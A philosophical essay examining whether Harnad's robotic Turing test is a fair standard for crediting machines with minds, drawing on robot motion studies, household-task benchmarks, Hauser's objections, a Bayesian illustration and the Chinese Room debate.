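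The researchers prepared 1,000 five-second clips, half showing people and half showing robots. Of the robot clips, 257 showed real robots, mostly at public events in 2025 such as the World Humanoid Robot Games, and 243 came from simulations. The clips cover 11 robot models and 15 kinds of action. Thirty raters each scored every clip from 0 (completely robotic) to 5 (indistinguishable from a person), which took about 17 hours per rater.

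| Action | People | Real robots | Simulated robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting | 4.18 | 2.63 | – |
| Walking | 3.92 | 2.61 | – |
| Dancing | 3.47 | 2.26 | 2.50 |
| Table tennis | 4.33 | 2.09 | – |
| Kicking a ball | 3.93 | 1.79 | 2.70 |
| Running | 3.73 | 1.47 | 2.45 |
| Boxing | 3.76 | 1.23 | 2.41 |
| Jumping | 4.43 | 1.20 | 1.97 |

Even people scored well below 5, so the human score for the same action is a fairer target. Real robots came closest to the human score in dancing and walking and were furthest from it in jumping, where they scored more than three points lower. Robots evidently have the most trouble with fast movements that need balance and quick changes of direction.

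Simulated robots scored higher than real ones wherever both have a score, which suggests that part of the difficulty comes from the hardware's limited joints and slow motors. But many of the simulated robots also had better movements to work from, because they were replaying recorded human movements adapted to a robot's body, and they still scored below people.

Li, Liu and colleagues dropped five of the 30 raters, whose scores were far from the group's average and who also ranked the clips differently from the group, according to the supplement to *Towards Motion Turing Test*. This was bound to make the other 25 look more consistent, but their rankings still had an average correlation of only 0.55 with the group's, where 1 would be perfect agreement. All the raters were students or researchers aged 20 to 30. I doubt that different raters would close a three-point gap in jumping, but they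 might well narrow the one in walking.

The software may also introduce errors because it was designed for human bodies. The researchers checked its output against hand-marked joints in 50 robot videos and discarded clips in which the figure came out distorted. They accept that small errors remain.

These averages may already be too low for the best robots. Li, Liu and colleagues also had raters score XPeng's IRON, a humanoid released in November 2025, and it averaged 4.36. That is higher than the score for people walking, but the comparison is rough because people's own scores varied so much from one action to another.

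*I-Robot*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, treats the resemblance as a security problem. It assumes that ordinary clothes are often enough to make a commercial humanoid look like a person, so someone could send one past a surveillance camera to fake an alibi. The researchers collected movements from people and 38 humanoid models, in 11 kinds of action, and trained a program to tell humans from robots by the sequence of poses alone. The program outperformed the standard classifiers they compared it with. As with the captions, a program may keep finding differences that people no longer notice.

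### Moving like a person and doing what people do

Li, Liu and colleagues also filmed people imitating robots. The raters' scores for these people partly overlapped with their scores for robots, and in some pairs of dances the person and the robot scored almost the same, even though the people had not lost any of their abilities.

Conversely, a robot could cross a room gracefully and then be unable to open the door. Moving like a person is different from being able to do what people do, so a test of one is a poor guide to the other. Similarly, in the caption task, the program GIT scored higher than another, BLIP, on a standard measure of caption quality, but BLIP was better at passing for human.

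Engineers usually measure how often a robot finishes its task. NVIDIA, the chip company, points out in describing its own robot benchmark that this success rate shows almost nothing about how the robot worked. A robot can succeed with slow, jerky movements, but it gets no credit for picking up the right object if it then drops it too early.

Harnad's test requires a robot both to handle objects and to move as a person does, but I think handling objects matters more to his argument. A robot with a stiff walk could still find, sort and handle things, as many people with bad hips do. Requiring a natural walk would make the test harder to pass, but failing for that reason alone would give us little reason to doubt that the machine had a mind.

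### Household work

Robots are furthest from human performance in ordinary practical work. eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* reports two figures from Stanford University's annual survey of AI, the 2026 AI Index. The best method succeeded 89.4 per cent of the time on RLBench, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks. On BEHAVIOR-1K, which is built around 1,000 realistic household activities, the best team completed the whole task only 12.4 per cent of the time.

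eWeek presents this as a contrast between the laboratory and the living room, but BEHAVIOR-1K is a simulation as well. The two benchmarks differ in their tasks. Household activities involve many steps, and a robot that does nine of them correctly and fails at the tenth has not finished the job. So the 12.4 per cent is good evidence that long chores are hard for today's programs, but it isn't a failure rate for real robots in real kitchens. Real robots could easily do worse with the same program, since they also have to cope with worn motors and slippery plates.

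The best result from real homes comes from a robot maker. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that the Californian company Figure tried its humanoids in 30 homes that were new to them. The robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds, and they finished the whole task in 56 per cent of trials.

A version of Figure's model trained without the company's data on human behaviour managed only 9 per cent. These robots seem to have got much of their skill from records of people doing things, just as chatbots learned to talk about the world from people who had lived in it. But the robot still has to fold the towel itself, and a towel in an unfamiliar house won't lie exactly like any in the data.

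Figure's 56 per cent and the simulated 12.4 per cent can't be compared directly, because one covers three chores and the other draws on a thousand. Both are far below what we expect of a healthy adult. A household would notice within a week if a lodger tried to make the beds and failed nearly half the time, and Harnad's test is supposed to last a lifetime. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* answers "Not quite" and reports that start-ups are beginning to test humanoids in homes, but that experts expect wider adoption to take years.

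Such scores measure a machine's ability only if the machine controls itself. Under teleoperation, a hidden person controls the robot from a distance, so a well-made bed largely reflects the operator's skill.

It is also hard to draw conclusions about Harnad's test from these results because they come from different machines. GPT-4.5 passed for a person in typed conversation, IRON moved well and Figure's robots made some of the beds, but Harnad requires a single candidate that can do everything. Combining these abilities is itself hard. A candidate helping to make a bed might be told to leave the blue pillow alone because the cat has just been sick on it, and would have to understand the sentence, find the pillow and change what its hands were doing, all in a second or two.

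### Artificial beavers and squirrels

Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022) described a similar gap in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*. They wrote that computers could beat anyone at chess, but nobody had built a system that could fetch a chess set from a shelf, lay it out and play a game by hand. They attributed this to a lack of basic abilities that people share with other animals, and proposed testing for those abilities directly.

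An artificial animal passes the "embodied Turing test" if its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of the living animal. Each species has its own version, so an artificial beaver might have to build a dam and an artificial squirrel to jump through trees. The test does not involve language. The artificial animal can be a robot or a simulation, and researchers would compare it with detailed recordings of real animals instead of relying on an interrogator's impression.

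Zador and colleagues suggested starting with simple creatures such as worms and flies, then moving on to fish, rodents and primates. They argued that abstract thought, which evolved recently, depends on perception and movement, which animals have been refining for over 500 million years. They therefore expected matching animals to be most of the work of building a general intelligence, and the step from there to humans to be much smaller. In 2022 they judged that no AI system was close to passing the test.

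Since then, machines have competed well with people in short typed conversations without first learning the physical skills of an animal such as a squirrel. This counts against the view that conversation requires those skills. It is less damaging to Zador and colleagues, who already knew that language models could converse surprisingly well and were predicting what it would take to cope flexibly with an unpredictable world. Results from household robots suggest that coping with such a world is still the harder problem.

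The artificial beaver test measures different abilities from Harnad's, so neither is a stronger version of the other. A machine that behaved exactly like a beaver couldn't answer a letter, and most people would be bad at what beavers do. Harnad also wanted a body to connect a candidate's words to the things they stand for, which doesn't apply to a beaver because it has no words.

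## Whether everyday judgment of other minds asks for as much

A robot that fails to make the bed nearly half the time is a long way from Harnad's standard. Harnad defends setting the standard so high on the ground that people already hold one another to it. The argument in Harnad's 1991 paper has three premises:

1. Our only ground for judging that other people have minds is that they behave as we do.
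2. People do far more than exchange words.
3. If two candidates do equally well on the only ground we have, it is arbitrary to credit one with a mind and not the other.

Harnad (1992) concludes in *The Turing Test Is Not A Trick* that once you can't tell a machine from a person, you have no basis "for denying of one what you affirm of the other". The robot does not have to match Einstein, since most people would fail that test too.

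This parity argument shows, at most, that matching us in everything is enough to be credited with a mind. Harnad's claim that his test is "no less (nor more) exacting" than everyday judgment also implies that people require a full match. But a doorman who admits anyone with a passport may also admit people with a driving licence. If we credit minds on much less than a full match, Harnad's claim about everyday judgment is false, but the parity argument is unaffected. That argument is open to challenge only if we have some ground besides behaviour for crediting others with minds.

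### Dogs, babies and pen-pals

Harnad described his test as "calling a spade a spade". Hauser replied that it was more like calling a steam shovel a spade, because our ordinary standards for judging that something has a mind are lower than Turing's, let alone Harnad's. When a dog whines at the door, its owner concludes that it wants to go out without first checking whether it can talk or perform human physical tasks.

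Hauser calls such everyday checks "partial Turing Tests". One kind of performance is enough to credit a creature with one mental ability, whatever else it can or can't do. When a baby turns towards a voice, her parents conclude that she hears it, many months before she can say so. Hauser quotes the philosopher Fred Dretske, who observed that we don't take people's inability to do differential calculus as a reason to deny that they can love, and asked why never feeling sick should count against a computer's ability to solve problems.

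Hauser also counts attributions to computers, such as "DOS detects keypresses" (DOS was an operating system of the time). This is the weakest part of his case, because many people would call such statements figures of speech. He answers that "DOS erased my files because it hates me" is plainly figurative, whereas "DOS recognizes the dir command" is not, and that anyone who thinks the verb has changed its meaning has to show it. But a smoke alarm literally detects smoke, and nobody credits it with a mind. Hauser's case doesn't depend on the computer examples, since the examples of dogs and babies are enough to support it.

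Disabled adults are a more awkward problem for Harnad. His test requires the same candidate both to see and to understand, so, read literally, it excludes blind people, and by the same reasoning deaf and paralysed people. Hauser goes further and doubts that anyone could pass. Many blind people hear better than most sighted people, dogs have a better sense of smell than people, and no individual can do most of what people collectively can do. That last point is a little unfair, because Harnad requires only the abilities of an ordinary person, so a robot could pass without playing the oboe. But sight is an ordinary human ability, and nobody doubts that blind people have minds.

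Harnad (1994), in *Does Mind Piggyback on Robotic and Symbolic Capacity?*, imagines you discovering that your lifelong pen-pal, supposedly an ageing playboy in Melbourne, is a machine in Los Alamos. He thinks your first urge would be to write once more and ask how your friend could have deceived you all these years. If so, letters alone can convince you that a correspondent has a mind, and that belief can survive learning that the correspondent never had a human body.

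Harnad adds that we would grow suspicious of a pen-pal who could never say anything about the photographs and other objects we enclosed. This brings only a little of the robotic test into the correspondence. A blind pen-pal couldn't comment on a photograph either, but would explain why. Programs can now caption pictures, so photographs alone might not expose the playboy.

One could defend Harnad by distinguishing what people check from what they assume. After five minutes with a stranger at a bus stop, you assume that she can also tie her shoes and recognise a kettle. If she could do nothing of the kind, and no injury or illness explained it, you might start to wonder about her. On this reading, the everyday standard covers the whole of human ability, though we check only a small sample of it. That is plausible for strangers, but it does not work for the dog, whose owner knows that it will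 never talk.

### Harnad's replies

Harnad foresaw the objection about blind people and answered that the better method is to explain the normal case first and its impairments afterwards. In an online discussion in 2011, Stuart Mirsky pointed out that many paraplegics could understand an offer of a hamburger without being able to act on it. Harnad gave the same answer, saying that we need a mechanism that can pass the full robotic test before we find out what happens when we cut back its senses and movements.

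Harnad's advice to model the normal case first is sensible for an engineer. People can lose their sight and keep their minds, but that doesn't mean a device that could only see would have a mind. The dog's whine probably also persuades us partly because the same dog greets visitors, sulks and hunts for its ball. Partial tests may therefore depend on a lot of background that Hauser doesn't mention. But Harnad's advice is about the order in which to build things. People who meet a blind woman credit her with a mind at once, whether or not anyone has modeled the normal case.

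Harnad gave a different answer for animals in AIList Digest (1986), an electronic newsletter about artificial intelligence, where he said that his test "admits of variants for other species". He also allowed variants for people with conditions such as paralysis or aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. He warned that we may know too little about how other animals live to judge them well, and that with severe impairments our intuitions and the validity of the test "probably break down".

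These variants let the dog pass, but they weaken the test. A dog passes the dog version by behaving like other dogs, just as a thermostat would pass a thermostat version by behaving like other thermostats. The dog's success impresses us only because we already believe that dogs have minds, and we can't have learned that from the dog version. Harnad recognised this difficulty in the extreme case, telling Mirsky that a test for a terminally comatose patient would be easy to pass but would be "no TT at all". Somewhere between the dog and the comatose patient, matching others of one's kind stops being informative, but Harnad gives no rule for deciding where.

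An anonymous reviewer of Hauser's paper proposed another solution, treating the tests as tests only for human-type minds. Hauser thought Harnad would not want this, because cats would then have real cat-type minds despite failing, and computers might likewise have real computer-type minds. If failing shows that a computer's apparent abilities are not real, it shows the same about a cat's.

Harnad's most convincing reply, made in his dialogue with GPT-4, is that Helen Keller, apart from being blind and deaf, had the same cognitive capacities as anyone else and was as indistinguishable from other people as someone who is colour-blind or tone-deaf. She could touch things and move normally, which gave her all the sensorimotor capacity she needed to connect words with what they stand for.

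Research on children blind from birth supports him. According to *A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition* (2026), their vocabulary and grammar can develop much as other children's do, though the timing varies. The gaps are narrow. Blind children have fewer words for things people can see but not touch, such as the moon, and in some studies they make more mistakes with speech sounds visible on the lips.

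But this reply lowers the original standard. Harnad's test required the ability to do everything people can do, whereas Keller needed only enough bodily ability to give her words meaning. How much is enough is unclear. Harnad calls her normal movement crucial because people learn about things partly by trying to do things with them, so somebody who had never been able to move would be a harder case. The lower standard also comes from Harnad's theory of how words get their meaning, which Keller's friends did not need in order to know that she had a mind.

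Everyday judgment therefore requires less than Harnad's test does, and he is wrong that the two are equally exacting. He can still say that a full match would be enough to credit a robot with a mind. Hauser points out that Turing thought of his own test in much the same way. Hauser quotes an earlier paper in which Harnad wrote that a mechanism that fails the verbal test "need not be assigned a mind", and suggests saying instead that it need not be denied one. Strictly, both can be true, since failure may leave the question open, but they differ on what to assume until it is settled.

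A sufficient condition can also be useless in practice. French illustrates this with a "Rock Test" of strength that uses a rock weighing 25 tonnes. Anyone who passed would certainly be strong, but nobody ever will, so the test can't help us find strong people. French used the comparison against Turing's verbal test, but it applies at least as well to a test that lasts a lifetime and includes physical chores such as laundry.

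### Brains and birth

The first premise of the parity argument is that behaviour is our only ground for believing in other people's minds. But we also know that other people were born, grew up, and have brains much like ours.

In the 1986 newsletter, John Cugini argued that the brain matters. He knew that his own mind depended on his brain because he lost consciousness whenever the dentist put him under. If a machine without a brain performed as well as a person, it would do so in a different way, and one could reasonably ask whether consciousness played any part.

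Harnad agreed that the brain causes the mind, but he thought having a brain was weak evidence of having a mind. He thought we know directly, from acting, that our minds drive our behaviour, whereas we only infer that our brains produce our minds. If a candidate had already passed the test, a real brain would make him very slightly more confident that it had a mind, and he would be more confident still about his identical twin. If the evidence from brain and performance conflicted, he wrote, "I'll go with performance every time". In 1994 he added that our ancestors knew next to nothing about brains, yet they credited one another with minds.

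The argument from history proves less than Harnad wanted. Our ancestors had never heard of neurons, but they knew that other people had mothers, bled when cut and grew old. Human behaviour and human origins have nearly always come together, so nobody has had to decide which of them mattered. Harnad's robot would be the first candidate with the full range of human behaviour but without human origins, so the way people ordinarily judge other minds can't settle which one matters.

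Harnad discussed patients so severely impaired that they do little more than blink, breathe and swallow. People are inclined to credit them with minds, and he conceded that "considerations of biological origins and humanitarian concerns" might explain why. He suspected that this was an overgeneralisation. Even if it is, the inclination counts against him, because it shows that people do not judge other minds by behaviour alone.

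### Three accounts of how we know

Even if people rely on biology to judge whether something has a mind, they may not be justified in doing so. That depends on how people know about other minds, and philosophers have offered three main accounts of this.

The argument from analogy, which John Stuart Mill defended in the nineteenth century, starts from one's own experience. When I burn my hand, I feel pain and shout. You burn your hand and shout, so you probably feel pain too. Hauser repeats two standard objections. The first is that the argument generalises from a single case, like concluding that every house in the street has a piano because mine does. The second is that even if I showed that I need my brain to think, I would not have shown that a brain is enough.

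The analogy is inconclusive for a robot, which behaves like you but is built differently. In Cugini's thought experiment, surgeons open you up and find electronic circuits where your brain should be, while most other people have ordinary brains. He thought you would then have more reason to attribute consciousness to electronic beings than to beings with brains. Harnad said the discovery might disturb him but would not change his mind about what counts.

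Hauser cites a remark by the philosopher Justin Leiber that supports Harnad. Each of us knows firsthand only that he himself thinks, not that human beings in general do. So we can't fairly judge other humans by a lenient standard and then demand special proof from chimpanzees or computers. Nor can we assume that other humans think just because they belong to our species. Cugini can still say that having a brain like mine is one more resemblance, and that an argument from resemblance gets stronger with each one.

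On a second account, we infer that other people have minds because that best explains what they do. If my friend has toothache, that explains her wince, her bad temper and her call to the dentist. Harnad objects that a complete theory of the brain could predict all this without mentioning feelings, but nobody has such a theory. And if other people are built as I am and were born as I was, it would be very odd for me to be the only one with feelings.

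That answer does not carry over easily to a robot, because we may know of another explanation for its behavior. Language models and some household robots have already gained much of their skill from records of how people talk and act. We would expect a robot trained this way to say "ouch" when a door shuts on its hand, whether or not it felt anything, because people in the records say "ouch". If a robot complained of pain without ever having met a human description of it, the complaint would be much harder to explain without supposing that the robot felt pain. Two candidates could therefore behave identically and still give us different reasons to believe they have minds.

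The Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein rejected the idea that we infer a hidden pain from outward signs. In his view, wincing and groaning are part of what gives the word "pain" its meaning. Philosophers later called such behaviour the "criteria" for pain. People can pretend, but we understand pretence only because people who behave this way are usually in pain. He remarked that it is hard to imagine a stone in pain, but that the difficulty vanishes when one looks at a wriggling fly. This fits Hauser's partial tests, since a fly has a limited range of behaviour.

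The philosopher John McDowell later developed a related view, that when someone is in pain and shows it, we can see that she is in pain, not merely movements that an actor might also make. On his view, the fact that actors sometimes fool us does not mean we never see real pain.

Neither view makes it easy to conclude that the robot has a mind. Wittgenstein wrote that we can say only of a living human being, and of what behaves like one, that it is conscious or unconscious, sees or is blind. Harnad's robot would behave like one. But criteria apply against a background of human life, and a follower of Wittgenstein could argue that a factory product lacks that background. On McDowell's view, we can see that the robot is in pain if it is, and we only seem to see it if it isn't. This doesn't help an observer who doesn't know which situation she is in.

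Hauser wants to keep reliable outward criteria, because without them we lose our only means of judging other people's minds. The 2011 discussion shows that what such criteria can establish depends on which mental word is at issue. William Robinson imagined a robot that had done his shopping for years and had correctly connected his new speakers to the receiver. He found it implausible that such a robot did not know what "speaker" meant, even if it felt nothing. Harnad agreed that a robot that did everything people do would probably understand. But he defines understanding as including a feeling of understanding, so no behaviour could amount to it. Doing a household chore might therefore satisfy Robinson's criterion for knowing a word without answering Harnad's question about feeling.

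### Testing a whole kind

Harnad's robot would live among things that people made and use words that people invented. Schweizer (1998) argued in *The Truly Total Turing Test* that this made even Harnad's test too weak.

Paul Schweizer distinguishes an individual from its kind. When we judge a stranger intelligent, we do so against a background of language, tools and customs that her kind produced. A robot that copes well with the same background shows that an individual of its kind can join in an intelligent way of life, but not that its kind could have created one. Schweizer therefore proposed testing the artificial kind itself, to see whether it can produce the whole context of intelligent behaviour that the verbal and robotic tests presuppose. One might imagine leaving a colony of robots on an island and returning after many generations to see whether they had a language, laws or a game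 as good as chess.

Schweizer returned to the proposal in *The Externalist Foundations of a Truly Total Turing Test* (2012). Externalism is the view that the meaning of a person's words depends partly on things outside her head, such as her surroundings and how other people use the words. If that is right, a single robot that speaks English may get the meaning of its words from the English speakers around it.

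Schweizer's test addresses a real worry about machines trained on what people have written and done, which is that much of the intelligence in their performance came from other people. But children also inherit their language, and we don't ask what a toddler has contributed to civilisation before crediting her with a mind. Early humans presumably had minds before they had produced much. Schweizer can reply that we already know what humans as a kind can do. Dogs are a more serious difficulty, because most people credit them with minds even though they have no literature or laws. His test seems better suited to deciding who deserves credit for an intelligent performance than to deciding whether the performer has a mind.

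### How can no evidence be better evidence?

Hauser objected that Harnad can't both deny that behaviour is evidence of a mind and claim that one behavioural test is better than another. He argued that a test is useful only if passing it makes what it tests for more probable.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, makes his point precise. It works with odds:

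odds after passing = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance that a candidate with a mind passes, divided by the chance that a candidate without one passes. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 100 out of 1,000 candidates have minds. The odds that any one of them has a mind are then 1 to 9. Suppose also that the candidates pass the two tests in these numbers:

| | Verbal test | Robotic test |
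|---|---|---|
| Candidates with minds that pass (of 100) | 60 | 48 |
| Candidates without minds that pass (of 900) | 180 | 36 |
| Likelihood ratio | 60% ÷ 20% = 3 | 48% ÷ 4% = 12 |
| Odds after passing | 3 to 9 | 12 to 9 |
| Probability that a candidate that passes has a mind | 25% | 57% |

With these numbers, passing Harnad's robotic test is much better evidence of a mind than passing the verbal test alone. Everyone who passes the robotic test has also passed the verbal one, so we can isolate what the body adds. Among candidates that pass the verbal test, 48 of the 60 with minds (80 per cent) also pass the robotic test, compared with 36 of the 180 without minds (20 per cent). The bodily part therefore has a likelihood ratio of 4, and multiplying this by the verbal test's ratio of 3 gives 12 for the robotic test as a whole.

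We learn less from a failure than from a pass. Failing the verbal test lowers the probability that a candidate has a mind from 10 per cent to 5.3 per cent, and failing the robotic test lowers it to 5.7 per cent. Failing the robotic test is slightly less informative because more than half of the candidates with minds fail it, much as blind and paralysed people would fail a literal version.

Adding Turing's beauty competition to the verbal test would leave the probability that a passing candidate has a mind at 25 per cent. If the competition eliminated half of the candidates that had passed the verbal test, regardless of whether they had minds, 30 with minds and 90 without would remain.

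Now suppose that, on each test, candidates without minds are as likely to pass as candidates with them. Both likelihood ratios are then 1, so a candidate that passes either test still has a 10 per cent chance of having a mind. Passing is no evidence of a mind, however hard the test is. These numbers illustrate Hauser's paradox. If Harnad means "no evidence" literally, his robotic test can't be better evidence than the verbal one.

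Harnad said "no evidence" because everything we observe is as compatible with a mindless body as with a mind. But two explanations can fit the same observation without being equally likely. A wet pavement is compatible with both rain and a burst pipe, and it is still a reason to expect rain. A mindless machine defined as behaving exactly as we do would pass any test of behaviour, but most mindless machines don't behave that way. To apply Bayes' rule, we would need to know how many mindless designs could pass compared with designs that have minds. That question is still open, and the rule itself can't answer it.

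In 1994 Harnad did not believe that a "Zombie", a being that behaves as we do but experiences nothing, could pass a test as strict as the robotic one. In 2011 he still thought it unlikely that anything could pass without feeling. Anyone who believes this should also believe that passing makes a mind more probable. Harnad could keep his scepticism and defend the robotic test only as a research goal, but then he would have to give up his 1991 claim that it offers the best chance of finding the true physical conditions for having a mind.

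Hauser avoids the paradox by accepting behaviour as strong evidence of a mind. But then a machine's success in the verbal test is evidence too, and the robotic test improves on it only if mindless machines have more trouble with the bodily part than candidates with minds do. We can't settle this by pointing to fluent programs that can't fold a towel, because we don't know whether those programs have minds. Harnad needs a separate reason to think that a mindless program could pass the verbal test but not the robotic one, and he finds it in Searle's Chinese Room.

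## Whether a robot escapes the Chinese Room argument

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) used the Chinese Room to argue against the claim, held by supporters of what he called "strong AI", that a program that could answer questions about a story literally understood it. One such program, by Roger Schank's group at Yale, answered questions about restaurant stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Anyone who hears this can infer that he didn't eat the hamburger. The program could answer such questions too, because it contained general information about restaurants.

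### The man in the room

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines being locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. People outside pass in a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. Then they pass in a third, with more rules for choosing which symbols to hand back. The rules identify the symbols only by their shapes. Unknown to Searle, the people outside call the first batch a "script", the second a "story" and the third "questions". They call the symbols he returns "answers" and the rules a "program".

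After a while Searle gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers get so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He answers questions about English stories equally well because he understands them, but he doesn't understand a word of the Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so he concludes that it doesn't understand Chinese either. *The Chinese Room Argument*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a narrow form of his conclusion, which is that the right program might make a computer seem to know a language but can't make it understand one.

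In what Searle called the systems reply, researchers at Berkeley said that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered by imagining that the man memorises everything, does the calculations in his head and works outdoors. The whole system is then inside him, and he still understands no Chinese.

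This answer doesn't rule out that something in the man understands Chinese, because something inside a person can have a feature the person lacks. A gallstone is hard, for example, but the person who has it is not. Supporters of the systems reply still need a reason to believe that something in the man does understand. Searle complained that their only reason was that the right answers came out, and whether that is enough was the point in dispute.

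The computer scientist Michael Dyer, in *Intentionality and Computationalism*, used two thought experiments to suggest that something in the room could understand Chinese even if the man doesn't. In the first, the man believes in democracy and knows little about China, while the Chinese answers are those of a well-informed communist. You would seem to meet a different person in each language, and Dyer asked why the English speaker's word should settle whether the other one exists. In the second, scientists discover that a tiny, intelligent creature controls all our neurons by following a book of instructions, without knowing what this produces. If that happened, we would hardly conclude that we had never understood English.

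In *Lost in the Hermeneutic Hall of Mirrors*, Harnad (1990) replied to Dyer that memorising meaningless symbols can cause no mental state except "intense boredom, perhaps a headache". Dyer had considered two minds taking turns, two minds in different parts of the brain and a merger of the two, but not the possibility that no new mind appears. Harnad also objected that Dyer's examples about neurons assume that neurons think by manipulating symbols.

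I think Dyer's creature damages Searle's argument, because it shows that whoever does the work can be unaware of a mind the work produces. But it doesn't show that memorising a program would produce a mind. Harnad later accepted that a second mind in the man's head was logically possible, but still thought it far more sensible to give up the idea that thinking is just running a program.

### Why one man can stand in for a computer

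On Harnad's reading, the Chinese Room argument works because the same program can run on very different things, such as a silicon chip or a man with a pencil. If having a mind consists in running the right program, anything that runs that program must have a mind.

Normally you can't find out whether something else has a mind without being that thing. But if running the right program is enough for understanding, Searle can become the candidate by running the program himself. He does so and reports that he understands nothing. Harnad calls this "Searle's Periscope" because it gives a view past the barrier that usually hides other minds.

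Harnad accepts that Searle can't tell whether the computer across the room understands Chinese. It might, just as a stone might. But if it does, the program can't be the reason, because Searle runs the same program without understanding Chinese. Someone who had grown fond of a computer pen-pal could still believe that this particular machine had a mind, but only by giving up the idea that the hardware doesn't matter. Harnad asks what they would think if engineers moved the program to a different computer every day.

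Another objection, from the computer scientist Patrick Hayes, is that Searle does not run the program at all, because a person who consciously reads and obeys instructions is doing something different from a machine that goes through them mechanically. Harnad answered in *Harnad responds* that Searle steps through exactly the same code and produces the same results. He promised to reconsider the argument if Hayes could give a principled rule for what counts as running a program, but warned that much of the theory that minds are programs relies on the looser standard that Searle meets.

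### The room inside a robot

Searle also considered a reply from researchers at Yale that anticipates Harnad's test. They imagined putting the computer inside a robot that could see through a television camera and use its arms and legs to walk about and hammer nails. They said this robot, unlike Schank's program, would genuinely understand.

Searle first pointed out that anyone who argues this concedes that understanding takes more than manipulating symbols. He then imagined himself inside the robot in place of its computer. Unknown to him, some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out make the motors move the robot's limbs. Even if the robot picks up a cup, Searle has only looked up one row of squiggles and copied out another. He concluded that the camera and limbs add nothing to the program's understanding.

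Searle went on to consider a robot whose whole behaviour is indistinguishable from a person's, which is close to what Harnad requires. He agreed that we would be unable to resist crediting such a robot with a mind as long as we knew nothing more about it. But if we learned that a man inside was matching meaningless symbols by rule, he argued, we would regard the robot as "an ingenious mechanical dummy", even though its behaviour had not changed.

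### Harnad's transducer argument

In *Minds, Machines and Searle* (1989), Harnad concluded that the Chinese Room does not threaten models of the mind that use more than symbols. In 1991 he applied this to robots by asking whether the candidate sees, instead of whether it understands Chinese.

A robot that behaves as if it sees must have transducers, devices that turn the light falling on them into some other form, such as electric signals. To repeat his trick, Searle must do everything the robot does internally and still not see. Harnad offers him two ways to try:

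- Searle receives only what the sensors send out. He is then leaving out part of the robot's work, so his failure to see tells us nothing about the robot. Harnad says that the systems reply would be perfectly correct here.
- Searle does the sensors' work himself by looking at the objects. But then he sees them.

Either way, he can't report that he did everything the robot does and that the seeing was missing.

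The point about leaving out the sensors seems right to me. Searle can't memorise a camera as he can a rule book, because rules describing how a camera works don't turn light into signals. The point also doesn't depend on changing the question. If the man is only part of the robot, his not understanding Chinese doesn't show that the robot doesn't understand it, just as his not seeing doesn't show that the robot doesn't see.

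The other half of the dilemma is weaker. When Searle looks at a cup, he sees it because he has a human brain. This means we can't use his experience as evidence against the robot, but it gives us no reason to think that a camera connected to different machinery sees anything.

### Blindsight

Hauser argued that the dilemma has a gap, because Searle could do the sensors' work without being conscious of doing it. The work requires him only to turn light into another form. Hauser compared this to "blindsight", a condition in which some people with brain injuries can correctly answer questions about objects in front of them while insisting that they see nothing.

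Hauser concluded that the Chinese Room argument either defeats both the verbal and robotic tests or threatens neither. If blindsight is a real but unconscious kind of seeing, then the man in the room may really understand Chinese unconsciously, and the argument threatens neither test. If real seeing has to be conscious, then a Searle with blindsight does everything the robot does without really seeing, and the argument defeats both. Hauser preferred the conclusion that it threatens neither.

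In his 2001 reply, Harnad repeated that the Chinese Room argument works only against a candidate that is purely a program, because only a program stays the same whatever runs it. A robot needs a particular kind of body, so the argument doesn't apply to it. The reply doesn't mention blindsight.

This reply can be developed into an answer. Searle could speak for the computer because his opponents held that a man and a computer running the same program must have the same mental states. Nobody claims that everything that turns light into signals must have the same mental states, so if Searle's eyes did the camera's job without conscious sight, we would learn nothing about the robot. The same would be true if Searle did see, so Harnad has to give up that half of the dilemma and rely on the simpler point that Searle can't become the robot.

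### Taking Searle's word for it

Hauser's deeper objection is to "privileged access", the assumption that people's own reports of what is in their minds override all outward evidence. From outside the room, somebody appears to understand Chinese perfectly well. We conclude otherwise only because Searle says he doesn't understand it, and Hauser saw no reason to trust Searle's report over the outward evidence.

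Hauser was also unsure what Searle would say. A man who could converse fluently in real time from a memorised program would have powers far beyond anything we know, and he might well feel that he understood the language. Hauser compared him with a tourist who relies on a phrase book. We wouldn't credit her with understanding Chinese while she has to look everything up, but we would give her some credit once she had memorised the book. The comparison is unfair because the phrase book tells her in English what each phrase means, which Searle's rules never do.

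Harnad thinks Searle can tell whether he understands Chinese, because Harnad counts a feeling as part of understanding, and Searle would notice that feeling if he had it. Harnad rejected unconscious understanding by arguing that only conscious minds have unconscious mental processes, and that everything else unconscious is as mindless as what goes on in a teacup. This argument rules out unconscious understanding in a computer that has no conscious mind, but not in the man in the room, who is conscious and so could have unconscious mental processes too.

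The man's behavior can show that he doesn't understand Chinese, without relying on his own report. In the 2011 Harnad discussion, William Robinson imagined someone passing in a note in Chinese that tells the man to press a green button whenever he wants a hamburger. The man hands back a thank-you in perfect Chinese but never touches the button, however hungry he gets. Joshua Stern imagined a note warning that the room is on fire. The man hands back a plea for the fire brigade but stays sitting quietly at his desk.

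Harnad agreed that the man can respond only in words, and said this is why the right test is robotic. But he denied that this is how Searle knows he doesn't understand. His difference with Robinson matters once the room is inside a robot, because the robot's finger can press the button even though the man inside has no idea that there is a button or a hamburger. By Robinson's standard the robot has passed the check that the man failed, but by Harnad's we still don't know whether it understands, because we don't know whether it feels anything.

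### Are sensors only peripheral?

Searle (1993), in *The Failures of Computationalism*, called Harnad's solution "ad hoc and ill motivated". In his view, Harnad had added transducers because the man in the room couldn't imitate them, and had not started from any study of how brains produce thought. Perhaps the robotic test does escape the Chinese Room, he wrote, "but who cares?" An electric engine can deliver the same power as a petrol engine while working differently inside, and he thought the same was true of computers and brains.

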